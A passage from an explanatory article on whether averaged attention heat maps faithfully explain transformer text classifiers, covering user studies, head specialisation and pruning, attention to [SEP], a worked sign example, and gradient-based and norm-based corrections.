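| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Text brightness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bar length | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Background colour had the lowest mental demand and effort, but plain text had the lowest frustration and the highest self-rated performance. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this is because the experts were used to plain text on this platform. With five participants and standard deviations of 11 to 31 points, the 9-point gap in mental demand may well be chance.

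The small sample also weakens the helpfulness results. Only five people rated the 1,000 labelled articles, 200 each, and one person's ratings are not independent of one another. The analysis of variance compared encodings and types of article but had no factor for the expert, so it probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. No one saw random highlights or highlights from another method, so the low ratings may reflect averaged attention, word highlighting in general, or a task in which the predicted label was nearly always right and left little to explain.

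### Better decisions or only more trust?

Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful the experts found the highlights, not whether the highlights made them more accurate. Other recent experiments did measure decisions, but their highlights did not come from attention weights.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4, a language model, gave verdicts that were right for 16 of every 20 items. In some conditions, its written output also marked passages as good praise, and these were shown as highlights. The highlights had no significant effect on accuracy. Professional tutors judged 70.3% of the items correctly with the verdict alone and 70.7% with highlights, while the other participants went from 74.2% to 76.2%. But the time per item rose from about 6 to 11 seconds for the tutors and from 7 to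 13 seconds for the others. Highlights also did not significantly change how often people followed a wrong verdict, whereas written reasons made them follow it more often.

Highlights can even have the opposite of their intended effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a heat map in which darker red marked words the model had generated with lower probability. The red was meant as a warning, but this group agreed with the model more often than a group that saw no uncertainty information, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. Users could point at a word to see its exact value and set a threshold for the colouring, so a crude display does not explain the result.

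*HoT* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. A language model tagged the facts in a question that its answer relied on, and people had up to two minutes to check each answer. The highlights made checking faster but also made people more likely to believe wrong answers. According to *HoT*, an earlier study by Ramírez and colleagues found that good highlights saved time and effort in classification tasks, while poor ones made people less accurate. Any benefit from averaged attention would then depend on whether it picks out useful words.

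Some readers hardly look at the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether students would drop out of university, first on their own and then after seeing an AI suggestion, which came with an explanation in most groups. One group saw highlighted cells in a table of student data, and the highlighting again did not come from attention. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and explanation. The second decision took about 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, and 3.2 times as long with bar charts. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% between the two decisions, but these figures include the group without explanations, so the suggestion alone may account for the gain.

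People's trust in a classifier can grow even when it does not improve. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed people passages from history and computer science textbooks with a classifier's predictions. They highlighted the five words that contributed most, taken directly from a simple word-based model without attention. The classifier was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds, but participants in both experiments (144 and 94 people) thought it was more accurate in the last round than in the first. This happened even though Honeycutt and colleagues had reversed the influence of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted as evidence for history. Everyone saw highlights, so the experiments do not show that the highlights caused the growing confidence.

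The remaining studies measured only opinions. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared two explanations of a fake-review detector. One coloured words by layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the class score backwards through the network. The other was a short text by a language model, which was given instructions based on the cues people use to spot fake reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (text much better), the text scored 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people saw graphics from methods such as SHAP and LIME. Adding a language model's description raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales.

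These preferences are not evidence of faithfulness. Naveed and colleagues did not test whether their texts matched the actual basis of the detector's decisions, and in their instructions they asked for explanations built on the cues that people already find convincing.

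## What is lost when heads are averaged?

In "not a dull film", "dull" has an averaged weight of 0.35, but neither head gives it that weight: head 1 gives it 0.60 and head 2 gives it 0.10. If the heads swapped rows, the mean would stay the same, but the decision might not, because each head multiplies its weights by its own value vectors. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write a layer's attention output as a sum over its heads, which is equivalent to concatenating their outputs and applying the output projection. At [CLS], the sum is

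$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} W^{(k)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^{(k)}\, v_t^{(k)},$$

where $v_t^{(k)}$ is head $k$'s value vector for token $t$ and $W^{(k)}$ is head $k$'s part of the output projection. The averaged score uses only the $\alpha$ terms. A weight of 0.60 in a head with small vectors may therefore change the [CLS] vector less than a weight of 0.10 in a head with large ones.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) criticized earlier studies of translation models for taking the mean or maximum of attention weights over heads. Both methods ignore how much each head matters and hide what individual heads do.

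### Heads with different jobs

In 2019, several groups looked for differences between attention heads. Clark and colleagues examined the 144 heads of a BERT model that had not been trained as a classifier. On average, four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Other heads matched particular grammatical relations. In one, the highest weight from a direct object went to its verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-distance rule. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the best fixed-distance rule. No head did well across all relations. The best one got 34.5% of them right, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

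Voita and colleagues found similar heads in translation models, and a first-layer head that attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head gave its highest weight to the rarest word in 66% of sentences that contained an uncommon word.

Some heads have no function that people can recognise. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted about 400 attention matrices from fine-tuned classifiers into five visual patterns and trained a network to sort the rest. Many heads attended mainly to neighbouring tokens or to [CLS] and [SEP]. Only the heads with irregular patterns seemed likely to capture linguistic relations beyond these. Such heads made up 32% to 61% of the total, depending on the task, and Kovaleva and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds on the share that capture such relations.

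*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) trained small BERT models from scratch on different amounts of text and again found heads that followed syntactic relations. How far the heads specialised depended on the amount of text.

The grammatical evidence comes from the rows of ordinary words, whereas a heat map usually shows the [CLS] row of the last layer. A head that links objects to verbs has no obvious function at [CLS], so its [CLS] row may reveal little about what it does. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two sentence-pair classifiers relied on the same two heads, in layers 2 and 4. Both heads gave high weights to words that appeared in both sentences, so the classifiers were probably comparing the sentences word by word. A last-layer heat map omits these heads, and an average over all 144 heads gives them 1.4% of the total weight.

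### Heads that a model can do without

Michel and colleagues tested how much heads matter by setting their outputs to zero. They started with a translation model and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder changed the score significantly when removed one at a time, and removing four of those eight raised it.

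They then removed more and more heads, starting with those they estimated to be least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable harm. BERT could lose about 40% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and up to 60% on SST-2, a set of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply.

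Another test kept only one of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, chosen on separate data. Accuracy on MNLI fell by 0.15 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The usual heat map for such a classifier averages the attention weights from all 12 heads, so it mixes the weights from one head that is enough for the task with those from 11 that the classifier can do without.

The 11 heads may still have contributed. Several heads may supply the same information, like the two adjectives in "a superb, brilliant film", so the model can still perform well without one of them. Voita and colleagues' results need the same caution. They gave each head a gate that training could close, and penalised the model for open gates. Closing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU, and the positional and syntactic heads closed last. But the encoder kept training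 as the gates closed, and some of the remaining heads took on new functions.

Some heads may make a classifier worse. Kovaleva and colleagues replaced the weights of one head at a time with equal weights for all tokens. On every task, this improved performance for at least some heads, and the largest gain on each task was between 0.1 and 1.2 points. These gains are probably overestimates, since each is the best of 144 attempts on the same validation data. But if a head does make a classifier worse, averaging still counts it as much as the most useful head.

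Later work showed that BERT does not depend mainly on a fixed set of specialised heads. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT five times on each of nine tasks, changing only the random starting values of the classification layer. They then removed heads and feed-forward networks for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. The five runs agreed poorly on which heads survived, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15 to 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the order in which they were removed made little difference. Heads that survived every run were also no more likely to have the irregular attention patterns that might reflect linguistic relations (correlation 0.015).

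*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) presents a theory that predicts that heads specialise and that some can be pruned safely. Splitting a fixed capacity among several heads reduces interference between the relations they represent, but heads that are too small represent relations poorly.

### Why [SEP] gets so much attention

Much of BERT's attention goes to tokens that carry almost no information about the text. Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Their passages had up to 128 tokens and contained [SEP] twice, so an even split would have given it about 1/64. Full stops and commas received much of the attention in the last layers. Fine-tuning does not remove the pattern. Kovaleva and colleagues found that [SEP] received the most attention in the last layer's [CLS] row on four of seven tasks, including SST-2,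 and punctuation received the most on the other three.

The usual explanation for heavy attention to [SEP] is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant to that head, so the weight has to go somewhere. [SEP] is convenient because it occurs in every input. If its value vector is small, a head that gives it nearly all the weight adds almost nothing to the [CLS] vector. Clark and colleagues call this a "no-op", a programmers' term for an instruction that does nothing. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

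Clark and colleagues also considered whether [SEP] might collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use. If so, attention from [SEP] should be spread widely, but more than 90% of it went to the two [SEP] tokens. From layer 5 onwards, changing the weight on [SEP] had little effect on BERT's predictions of masked words.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) by measuring the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. For [SEP], larger weights went with smaller vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little to the output. For ordinary tokens, weight and vector size were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

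An ordinary softmax can never output an exact zero, so keeping a head's output close to zero requires very large differences between matching scores. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, suspected that these differences caused the extreme values they had seen inside BERT, so they pretrained BERT with a softmax that can output exact zeros. The largest internal value fell from about 735 to about 20, and the model predicted masked words slightly better.

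The explanation does not cover every head that attends to [SEP]. On three tasks, many of the heads that survived all of Prasanna and colleagues' runs attended mainly to special tokens and punctuation, even after correcting for vector size. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) subtracted the part of the attention weights that cancels out when multiplied by the value vectors and so cannot affect the output. On most tasks, [SEP] then no longer dominated the last layer's [CLS] row, but SST-2, the task closest to the running example, was an exception. Their method also normally changes nothing for texts of 64 tokens or fewer in BERT-base, because the weights normally contain a part that cancels out only if the text has more tokens than a value vector has entries.

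A head that does nothing for one text may matter for another. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B, a generative model, in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or the code-sharing site GitHub. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generative models have a similar surplus of attention, which tends to go to the first token.

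### Average first or renormalise first?

In the running example, head 2 gives [SEP] half its weight, so head 2 affects the word scores less if averaging comes before renormalising. The table shows both orders.

| | not | a | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, renormalised | 0.118 | 0.059 | 0.706 | 0.118 |
| Head 2, renormalised | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Renormalise, then average | 0.281 | 0.085 | 0.464 | 0.170 |
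| Average, then renormalise | 0.231 | 0.077 | 0.538 | 0.154 |

Averaging the heads before renormalising gives a weighted average of the two renormalised heads, with each head weighted in proportion to the total attention it gives to words. Head 1 therefore counts for $0.85/(0.85+0.45) = 65\%$ and head 2 for 35%, instead of 50% each.

The gap grows when a head gives nearly all its weight to special tokens. If head 2 gave [CLS] and [SEP] 0.98 in total, "not" 0.017 and each of the other words 0.001, renormalising it would raise its score for "not" to 0.85. Averaging it with head 1 would then make "not" the top word, with 0.484 against 0.378 for "dull". If the heads were averaged before renormalising, "dull" would be the top word, with 0.691 against 0.134 for "not". The first result depends mostly on how head 2 divided the last 2% of its weight, which is probably close to noise if the head had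 no function for this text.

Averaging first is therefore the better default, but it is a crude correction because it depends only on the weights. Bondarenko and colleagues also found heads that put much of their weight on [SEP] and punctuation but the rest on tokens with larger value vectors. Such a head can have a real effect on the output through a small share of its weight, and averaging first would underestimate that effect.

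Neither order corrects for punctuation, which usually stays in the text as if it were a word. If the example ended in a full stop and head 2 gave it the 0.50 that now goes to [SEP], the full stop would have a mean of at least 0.25 and score higher than "not". Users can drop punctuation along with the special tokens, but they should report it, because a classifier may use an exclamation mark.

### Other ways to combine heads

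Taking the maximum over heads limits the influence of heads that attend to [SEP], since their small weights on words are rarely the largest. After the special tokens are dropped and the remaining values renormalised, the maximum gives "dull" 0.632 and "not" 0.211. The maximum favours heads that concentrate on one token. Voita and colleagues found that such heads tended to be the important ones in their translation models, but the most important head in the first layer, the one for rare words, spread its weight widely. Taking the maximum also means that a single useless head can determine a word's score.

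Another option is to use only the important heads. Prasanna and colleagues' results suggest that choosing them once for all texts is risky, because two classifiers trained on the same data may lead to different choices. Choosing heads separately for each text, as Mylonas and colleagues do, avoids this problem but takes more computation.

A third option keeps all the heads but weights them by importance. *GMAR* (2025) does this for image classifiers, which attend to image patches instead of words. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the attention layers and splits it by head. Each head's importance is the sum of the absolute values of its gradients (L1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). *GMAR* scales the importances to sum to 1, multiplies each head's attention matrix by its scaled importance and then combines the layers by attention rollout.

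The paper tested the method on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, and compared it with plain rollout and with Grad-CAM, an older gradient method for images. "Average drop" is the percentage fall in the model's confidence when it is given only the highlighted regions, and "average increase" is the percentage of images for which its confidence rises. "Insertion" and "deletion" track the class probability as pixels are added or removed in the order given by the explanation.

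| | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |
| Plain rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 56.1 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |

Weighting the heads improved on plain rollout in all four tests, although the gain in the insertion test was small and Grad-CAM still did better in two of the four. These results come from one model and one image dataset, so they do not show that the method would improve heat maps of text.

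The method also has two weaknesses that would carry over to text. It discards the sign of the gradient, so a head that lowers the predicted class's score can get as much weight as one that raises it. And a gradient measures how much the class score would respond to a change, so a head that adds almost nothing to the score can still get a large weight. Michel and colleagues' importance score avoids the second problem because it multiplies the gradient by the head's output, which is close to zero for such a head.

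In the running example, "dull" would keep the highest score under most weightings of the two heads. If head 1 counted for 80% and head 2 for 20%, "dull" would score 0.649 and "not" 0.156 after renormalising. With the proportions reversed, "dull" would still lead, by 0.377 to 0.340. "Not" would score highest only if head 1 counted for less than a sixth of the total.

The mean has practical advantages over all these methods. It needs no gradients, training data or tuning, and two people who follow the same steps get the same scores. It is also stable, because with 12 heads, changing one head completely can move a token's mean weight by at most 1/12, or about 0.083, but can move the maximum by almost 1. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention patterns, and averaging similar heads loses little. However, they studied BERT before fine-tuning, and Kovaleva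 and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the last two layers most on nearly every task.

Users can check how similar the heads are for their own classifier by plotting the 12 [CLS] rows next to the mean. If the rows are similar, the choice between the mean, the maximum and a weighted average hardly matters. If half of the heads give the most weight to "dull" and the other half to "not", the ranking depends on how the heads are weighted, and users cannot determine the right weighting from the attention weights alone.

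## Does a high score mean that the word supports the decision?

A high averaged attention score means the heads gave a lot of weight to a word's value vectors. Those vectors can raise or lower the predicted class's score, depending on the vectors themselves and on the matrices that process them afterwards. The word with the highest attention score can therefore count against the decision.

### When the darkest word is the counter-evidence

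Suppose the classifier of "not a dull film" has only one layer, with the two heads from the earlier tables. Its output is the mean of the two heads' outputs, and it labels a text positive when the output is above zero. The final matrix turns each value vector into a single number, its effect on the positive score. Let this effect be −1 for "dull" in both heads, +1 for "not" in head 1, +8 for "not" in head 2, and zero for the other four tokens in both heads. Each head's output is the sum of these effects, weighted by the head's attention weights.

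| | not | dull | All six tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention weight | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Head 1: effect of the value vector | +1 | −1 | – |
| Head 1: weight × effect | +0.10 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| Head 2: attention weight | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Head 2: effect of the value vector | +8 | −1 | – |
| Head 2: weight × effect | +1.60 | −0.10 | +1.50 |
| Mean attention weight | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1 |
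| Mean of weight × effect | +0.85 | −0.35 | +0.50 |

"Not" contributes +0.85 to the output and "dull" contributes −0.35, so the total is +0.50 and the verdict is positive. But the heat map highlights "dull" most strongly, because its mean weight is more than twice that of "not". A reader would probably think "dull" is the main reason for the positive verdict, although it is the only word that lowers the output.

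An erasure test confirms this. After a deletion, the softmax divides the whole weight among the remaining tokens. Without "dull", the weight of "not" rises from 0.10 to 0.25 in head 1 and from 0.20 to 0.22 in head 2, and the output rises from 0.50 to 1.01. Without "not", the output falls to −0.40 and the verdict becomes negative. (Both figures assume that the other tokens' matching scores and value vectors stay the same.)

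Deleting "dull" changes the output by 0.51, more than its contribution of 0.35, because the deletion also increases the weight on "not". For the same reason, deleting a word that contributes nothing can change the output, which rises to 0.56 without "film". A word's contribution and the effect of deleting it are both reasonable measures of influence, but they measure slightly different things. Here, both rank "not" first and give "dull" a negative sign.

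The mean over heads also hides which weight went with which effect. "Not" has a mean weight of 0.15 and a mean effect of 4.5, whose product is 0.675. Its actual contribution is 0.85, because its weight is larger in the head where its effect is larger. If the two heads swapped their attention weights but kept their value vectors, the contribution of "not" would fall from 0.85 to 0.50 and the output would fall from 0.50 to 0.15, but the heat map would not change.

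### What gradients and LIME include

For a one-layer classifier of this kind, Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that gradient methods and LIME produce. With $K$ heads, the classifier's output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^{(k)}, \qquad f^{(k)} = \sum_t \alpha_t^{(k)} u_t^{(k)}, \qquad u_t^{(k)} = W_\ell^{(k)} v_t^{(k)} .$$

Here $\alpha_t^{(k)}$ is the weight that [CLS] gives to token $t$ in head $k$, $W_\ell^{(k)}$ is the part of the final layer that applies to this head's output, and $u_t^{(k)}$ is the effect from the running example. Averaged attention keeps the $\alpha$ terms and leaves out the $u$ terms.

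Their first theorem gives the gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding $e_t$, which shows how the output responds to a small change in that embedding. With $W_V$ and $W_K$ for the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ for the query at [CLS] and $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors, it is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\alpha_t^{(k)}\big(W_\ell^{(k)} W_V^{(k)}\big)^{\top} + \frac{\alpha_t^{(k)}}{\sqrt{d}}\big(u_t^{(k)} - f^{(k)}\big)\big(W_K^{(k)}\big)^{\top} q^{(k)}\Big].$$

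The first term describes the effect of changing a word's embedding while the attention weights stay fixed. The change alters the value vector, which affects the output through the final layer. Within a head, the two matrices are the same for every token, so only the attention weight differs from word to word. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some gradient scores correlate with averaged attention.

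The second term describes how the attention weights respond. A change in the embedding also changes the token's key, so the token may receive more weight, leaving less for the others. This raises the head's output if the token's effect is above the current output $f^{(k)}$ and lowers it if the effect is below. In head 1 of the example, "film" has an effect of 0 and the head's output is −0.50. If "film" received more weight, the output would rise, because some of that weight would come from "dull".

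If the value and key matrices have no added constants, as Lopardo and colleagues assume, gradient times input gives token $t$ the score

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_t^{(k)}\Big[u_t^{(k)} + \big(u_t^{(k)} - f^{(k)}\big)\,m_t^{(k)}\Big],$$

where $m_t^{(k)}$ is the matching score before the softmax. The first part is the word's contribution from the table. The second part is a weakness of the method, because it depends on the absolute level of the matching scores, which has no influence on the attention weights.

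The second theorem concerns LIME, which puts a placeholder for unknown words in place of those it leaves out. For a word $j$ that occurs once, its coefficient approaches

$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\alpha_j^{(k)} u_j^{(k)} - \alpha_{h,j}^{(k)} u_{h,j}^{(k)}\Big),$$

where the terms with $h$ are the attention weight and the effect of the placeholder at the same position. The factor in front is the same for every word, so it changes neither the signs nor the ranking. LIME therefore measures how much more the word contributes than the placeholder would. If the placeholder contributes nothing, the coefficients are proportional to the contributions, and "not" and "dull" get opposite signs. If the placeholder happened to raise the positive score as much as "not" does, the coefficient of "not" would be close to zero. The choice of placeholder is thus part of the explanation.

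This formula is an approximation that assumes many random copies, a wide range of perturbations, and a long text that repeats no words but is still much shorter than the maximum input length. It is not precise for a text of only six tokens. Lopardo and colleagues trained the classifier on film reviews, many of which repeat words, and found that the formula still predicted LIME's output well for a review of 99 tokens with 71 distinct words.

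Both theorems cover the case in which the final layer maps a word's value vector to zero. The word then contributes nothing, however much attention weight it gets. LIME's coefficient doesn't reflect that weight, but the heat map can still show the word in the darkest colour.

In a less extreme, practical example from the paper, which used one text given to a sentiment classifier, only the mean and the maximum over heads ranked "popular" first. All methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as a negative contribution.

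The theorems do not carry over directly to BERT. Lopardo and colleagues' classifier has no residual connections and no feed-forward networks, so its output is an exact sum over tokens. Residual connections alone would be easier to handle, because they are linear. But BERT also applies a nonlinear function to the sum of all the value vectors, so the effect of one vector can depend on the others. Further layers also mix information from different words into each position.

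Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads. On one negative review, they compared LIME's coefficients with the mean attention in the classifier's first layer. The correlation was −0.424, but it rose to 0.672 when they ignored the signs of the coefficients. In that review, attention indicated fairly well how much words mattered, but not whether they counted for or against the decision. One review is too few to show how often this happens.

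### How often the top word points the wrong way

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often explanations get the direction wrong. Their test takes the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, $w(x^*)$, and removes it. It then computes the change in the model's confidence in the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

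$$\Delta C = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x \text{ without } x^*) .$$

If $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs, the explanation violates faithfulness for this text. Attention scores are always positive, so a violation means that removing the top token made the model more confident, as in "Not a dull film". Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a token (cutting it out, setting its attention weight to zero and replacing it with a mask token) to depend less on any one kind of damaged input.

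They applied the test to text models that have an LSTM or a convolutional network and one attention step, and to transformers and other models that answer questions about images. The table gives the share of violations for raw attention and three variants on two text datasets (Yelp reviews and AG News topics) and one dataset of questions about images.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | Image questions |
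|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

On Yelp, removing the token with the most attention raised the model's confidence in nearly a third of cases. Multiplying each weight by its gradient almost eliminated the problem.

Attention often gives its highest score to a token that is not the main reason for the decision, even if readers draw no conclusion about direction. In the third row of the table, multiplying attention by the size of the gradient halves the violations on Yelp and cuts them by three quarters on AG News. Like attention alone, this score is never negative, so the whole improvement comes from putting a different token first. This weakens the objection that the test is unfair because heat-map colours show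 only importance.

Averages over all datasets show a larger problem in transformers.

| Score | Other models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention × vector size | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |

Raw attention in the transformers was hardly better than random scores. Liu and colleagues suspected that depth was the cause. When they added nonlinear layers to the simpler models on two review datasets, violations increased for almost every method. But the only transformers they tested were VisualBERT and LXMERT, which combine text with images, so raw attention may do better or worse in a BERT text classifier.

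The test has two other limits. It covers only the top token, and it uses the effect of removing that token as the measure of its true importance, although the output may change only because the remaining text is odd. But this second problem affects all methods in the table and cannot easily explain a gap between 0.31 and 0.02.

### Adding the size and direction of the value vectors

One repair stays close to the attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues replace the weight with the length of the vector that a token adds to a head's output after the output projection:

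$$\big\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \big\rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, and $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are learned parameters. A large weight on a short vector, as is typical of [SEP], now gives a low score.

The correction also matters for ordinary words. Within a BERT head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths averages 22% of their mean. Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), whereas attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). BERT therefore limits the influence of common words such as "a" largely by giving them shorter vectors, which a map of the weights alone does not show.

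In the running example, if the vectors had only one dimension, the lengths would be 0.85 for "not" and 0.35 for "dull". The ranking would be right, but both scores would be positive because a length has no sign. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and a long one may point in a direction that doesn't affect the final layer's output. Each word also gets the same score for every class. These limitations may explain why using vector length lowered violations only from 0.309 to 0.244 in Liu and colleagues' simpler models and from 0.454 to 0.423 in transformers.

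Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the direction. If $\tilde{v}_j$ is a token's value vector after the output projection and $o_i$ is the attention layer's total output at position $i$, the score in a given head is

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j) .$$

The cosine is positive if the token's vector points roughly the same way as the total output and negative if it points the opposite way. The scores sum to 1 over all heads and tokens. In a one-dimensional version of the running example, "not" would score $0.85/0.50 = 1.7$ and "dull" would score $-0.35/0.50 = -0.7$. The score for "not" is above 1 because its contribution cancels that of "dull" as well as producing the final output.

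Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the scores on four generative language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weights identified the important tokens least well. Scores that included vector lengths did better, and scores that also included direction did better still. They ranked tokens by the absolute value of the score, so the experiment supports using the score's size as a measure of importance but does not test its sign.

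The sign is also relative to the layer's own output, although a reader of a heat map might expect it to be relative to a class. A token that reinforces the output may be reinforcing a part that the classifier ignores, or one that lowers the score of the predicted class. Determining the token's effect on the class requires following the calculation through to the class score.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

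The gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight accounts for every computation between them, so its sign shows whether a small increase in the weight would raise or lower that class's score. In the one-layer example, the gradient for a token in head $k$ is $u_t^{(k)}/K$. Multiplying it by the weight and summing over the heads gives exactly +0.85 for "not" and −0.35 for "dull". For the negative class, both signs reverse.

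Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, apply this idea to all the layers of BERT. For a class score $s$, a model with $L$ layers of $K$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens, the score of token $t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{LKT}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{it}^{(l,k)}\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_{it}^{(l,k)}}\Big).$$

When attention weights are weighted by the gradient of the class score, a token scores highly if it receives a lot of attention and more attention to it would raise the class score. The gradient also removes irrelevant rows of the attention matrix. In the last layer, every row except that of [CLS] has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't contribute to the scores.

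The maximum in the formula sets negative gradients to zero. Barkan and colleagues found that a typical text has very many near-zero weights with negative gradients, and that the sum of these negative terms could cancel the few large positive ones. They checked this by masking all but the top 30% of tokens in IMDB film reviews. BERT's F1 score was 0.957 on the full text, 0.949 with the tokens chosen by Grad-SAM, and 0.743 when the ranking included negative gradients, which was lower than with attention alone (0.837).

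Liu and colleagues, by contrast, got very good results with signed gradients. The results probably differ because of the number of terms. A model with one attention step has one weight and one gradient per token, whereas Grad-SAM sums 144 matrices, so small negative terms can accumulate.

Removing negative gradients also removes counter-evidence. For the positive class, "dull" would get a score of zero, the same as "film", so a reader could not tell that the classifier predicted positive despite "dull". A second map, computed for the negative class, would give "dull" a score above zero. Grad-SAM can also overstate a word's contribution. If a word raises the score by 1 in one head and lowers it by 1 in another, it contributes nothing overall, but Grad-SAM counts only the increase.

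A gradient is also a local measure. It describes the effect of a small change in one weight while all the others stay fixed, which cannot happen in a softmax. It may also be close to zero where the class score has levelled off. Gradients match contributions exactly in the running example only because the output there is a plain weighted sum.

### Retraining with a score for each word

The previous repairs explain an existing classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, change the classifier instead. Their models have a single attention layer on top of an encoder such as BERT or an LSTM. Normally, this layer computes the sum of the encoder's vectors $h_i$ weighted by attention. They multiply each term by an additional number $s_{x_i}$:

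$$c = \sum_i h_i\,\alpha_i\,s_{x_i} .$$

This number depends only on the word at position $i$, not on its context. In the simplest version, the model learns one parameter per vocabulary word, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the entries. A second version learns a separate parameter for each entry of the embedding. The number can be negative. Chrysostomou and Aletras, who call the method task-scaling, hoped it would tie each term more closely to the word itself, because an encoder's vector at one position also contains information from other words.

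With BERT as the encoder and tokens ranked by attention times gradient, removing the top-ranked token changed 5.7% of decisions at baseline, 8.0% with the simplest version, 9.3% with the second, and 4.0% with the third, which adds a convolution. The share of tokens that had to be removed before the decision changed fell from 52% at baseline to 29% with either of the first two versions.

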